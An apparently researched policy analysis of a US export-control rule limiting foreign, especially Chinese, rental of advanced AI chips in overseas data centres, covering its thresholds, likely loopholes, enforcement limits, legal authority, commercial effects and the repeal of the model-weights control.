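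The second part of the rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter, reexporter or transferor files reports, which Katten describes as monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

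A Malaysian university that wants ten chips for medical research therefore needs a licence, while an American cloud company can bring in thousands without one. The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier for the US government to supervise. It also gives them an advantage over local competitors, who have to wait for US approval to expand.

### What falls on each side of the line

The table applies the rule to hypothetical rentals of H100s by companies with no licence. Several answers are uncertain because BIS has not yet explained how to apply the threshold.

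| Rental | Million TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company has 700 chips at one site for a year | 11.1 | No |
| The same company has 800 chips for one day | 12.7 | Apparently yes |
| It has 500 chips at each of two linked sites | 15.8 | Yes |
| It has 700 chips from each of three unconnected providers | 33.2 | Apparently not at any of them |
| Ten unrelated Chinese companies have 100 chips each at one site | 15.8 | Unclear |
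| A Chinese shop uses 1,000 chips only to recommend products | 15.8 | Yes, but exempt |
| A Singaporean company with a 30% Chinese shareholder has 5,000 chips | 79.2 | Not covered if it has no Chinese parent |
| A Chinese company has 5,000 chips in Virginia | 79.2 | Apparently not covered |

TPP measures speed, so it does not count how long a customer keeps the chips. The company with 700 chips for a year gets 6.1 million chip-hours, while the company with 800 chips for a day gets 19,200. Only the second seems to need permission, although the first could train a much larger model. A limit on total chip-hours would fix this, but operators would have to track each customer's use over time.

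It is unclear whether the ten small companies' use counts together, because BIS and the law firms sometimes write of computing power for "a company" and sometimes for "companies". If it does, a data centre has to add up the use of all its Chinese customers and may have to turn away an eleventh company, even a harmless one. If it does not, one data centre could serve dozens of such companies with thousands of chips in total.

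The rule does add up use at linked sites, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This stops an operator from splitting one large customer's use between two of its own buildings. It helps less when the customer splits its use between competing operators, because each can truthfully report 700 chips without knowing about the other.

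Running a finished model on compute split this way is easy, because each request can go to a different site. Training is harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each update takes two bytes, the sites exchange about 200 gigabytes at every step. That takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit line, while the calculation may take only ten seconds. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that exchanges updates only about every 500 steps, which would cut the delay to about 3% of the training time. They tested it on small models, so it is uncertain how well it would work for a barred company training a very large one. Joining the sites this way might also make them "linked", but the rule could be enforced only if someone detected the connection.

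Hidden ownership is the other obvious way round the rule. The licence requirement depends on a company's headquarters and its ultimate parent, so a firm could move its head office to Singapore or transfer its shares to friendly owners. Suppliers must check more broadly, for any indirect Chinese ownership or control. These checks might uncover the 30% shareholder in the table, but such a stake does not by itself require a licence. People who lend their names to proxy accounts could also lend them to a shell company, though a shell company renting 5,000 chips attracts more attention than an individual with a Claude subscription.

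Chips that stay in the United States, as in the Virginia example, appear to fall outside the licence, because it covers exports and dealings abroad and BIS describes its aim as controlling foreign data centres. The January 2024 proposal would have applied to American cloud companies and could have exposed customers using such chips, but it was never finalised.

A company's nationality is also only a rough indication of how it will use computing power. BIS says it wants to keep computing power from models that support weapons, cyberattacks and espionage, but a Chinese drug company needs the same licence as an arms manufacturer. The exemption for recommender systems depends on use instead, and may be the hardest part of the rule to enforce. A Chinese video company could run recommendations on its chips during the day and train a language model on them at night. To prevent this, the data centre's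 operator would have to monitor what the customer runs, which many customers would refuse to allow.

### Cutting off a customer

A data centre operator that discovers a false declaration can end the rental within minutes, and the customer has no copy of the chips to use instead, but it keeps whatever the chips have already produced. Developers save their models regularly during training, so a company that loses its chips on day 100 of a 150-day run can take the latest copy elsewhere and finish the remaining 50 days there. If it loses them on day 151, it already has the complete model. Revocation therefore works best early, before the customer has used the chips much, so the checks at the start of a rental matter more than the ability to cancel it later.

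The US government cannot directly end a rental in Malaysia. NVIDIA's chips have no switch that would let BIS turn them off, so the government depends on the operator, who earns money from the customer, to end the rental. The government can, however, restrict future chip exports to the operator. That threat is serious for a data centre that needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, but less so for an operator that plans to run its present machines until they wear out and then close.

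BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and adding the people involved to the US trade blacklist. These threats may lead a foreign government to cooperate, but they may also lead it to buy chips from someone else.

### The government's case and the objections

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and this is its best argument. A limit on sales alone mainly changes who owns the data center, because a Chinese company can still rent the chips in it. If the company needs permission to own 1,000 advanced chips in Malaysia, it is hard to explain why it may rent them for three years without permission.

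The opposite view is that renting should be treated more leniently because it is easier to supervise. A data centre operator has a contract with the customer, measures its use and can cut it off. A customer that turns to smuggled chips has no such operator. Egan and Heim wanted KYC partly so that governments could see who was building advanced models, and a company that expects a refusal has a strong reason to hide. The force of this objection depends on how often BIS approves requests. If its case-by-case review approves civilian projects, many customers would keep renting openly, but the rule is too new to know whether it will.

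BIS may lack the legal power for part of the rule. WilmerHale thinks the rule seems to expand BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act suggests BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS has a fairly good case for new shipments, because it has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. Its case is weaker when a foreign company starts renting out chips it already owns. No chip crosses a border or changes hands, so BIS has to treat a new customer as a new use of the chip. That comes close to regulating the service itself, which the old advice had placed outside the regulations.

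A company would also have difficulty testing this in court, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging government agencies. A judge may still consider whether BIS has exceeded its powers.

Data centres with many Chinese customers have the most money at stake. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA had told operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 10,000 B200s could have followed that instruction and still rented 4,900 of them to one Chinese customer. Under the new rule, it can supply only 333 without a licence. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour, the other 4,567 chips would bring in $120 million a year.

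The operator might not lose all of that, because it can rent the same chips to others. If demand is strong, it may lose only a few weeks' income and have to pay to find new tenants. An operator that borrowed money to build a site for one Chinese client would be in much more trouble.

Customers of the remaining data centres lose some confidentiality. A cloud company may not want a chip supplier to see its client list, especially if the supplier also sells computing services, and a start-up may not want anyone to know how many chips it uses. An outside auditor could check the list and certify only that use by restricted companies stays below 12 million TPP. This would disclose much less. However, the supplier must keep records of the data centre's checks, and BIS may want more detail than a certificate provides.

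Many operators will probably refuse all Chinese customers. A client with 50 chips is far below the threshold, but checking its owners, its own customers and its future plans may cost more than the business is worth. This would harm small companies that BIS did not mean to restrict.

Some of this business could go to data centres that use chips made outside US control. This would hurt American companies and weaken the policy, since BIS would have no control over those data centres. It depends on whether China can make enough good chips to export. While Chinese developers are short of computing power, a Malaysian operator may struggle to buy Chinese chips in large numbers, but this gets easier as Chinese production grows.

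Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Such records would help the government find large undeclared sites, but would not show who was renting the machines.

### The control on model weights

The November rule also settled what remained of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created a worldwide licensing system for chips and the first control on model weights. That control, classified as ECCN 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except those with published weights.

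The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it, but did not remove the text from the regulations. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, still included instructions for applying under the rule's limits for each country. So the entry for weights was still in the regulations when Commerce ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals away from its models, even though BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

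According to Holland & Knight's December account, the new rule removes ECCN 4E091 and a provision that extended this control to weights produced abroad with American technology. It also removes the licence exceptions for low volumes of chips and for trusted AI companies, and the programme for approved data centres.

BIS repealed "most" of the Diffusion Rule, as law firms put it, but kept two provisions on chips. According to Morrison Foerster, one is a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips. The firm also lists the worldwide reach of the rule that subjects foreign-made chips to US controls if they depend on American technology. This second provision is important for remote access because most advanced NVIDIA chips are made in Taiwan. BIS kept no part of the control on weights.

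A Chinese company therefore needs its supplier to get a licence before it can rent 800 H100s in Malaysia, but no entry on the control list specifically covers the weights of a model that took a hundred times as much computing power to train. This gap matters less than it might seem to, because developers of closed models have their own commercial reasons to guard the weights, and a licence requirement would not have stopped a thief. The requirement would mainly have affected developers that wanted to run closed models in foreign data centres, which would have needed a licence or an exception to send the weights there. Without the entry, BIS would have to rely on its general powers over dangerous buyers and uses, or write to a single company as it did to Anthropic.
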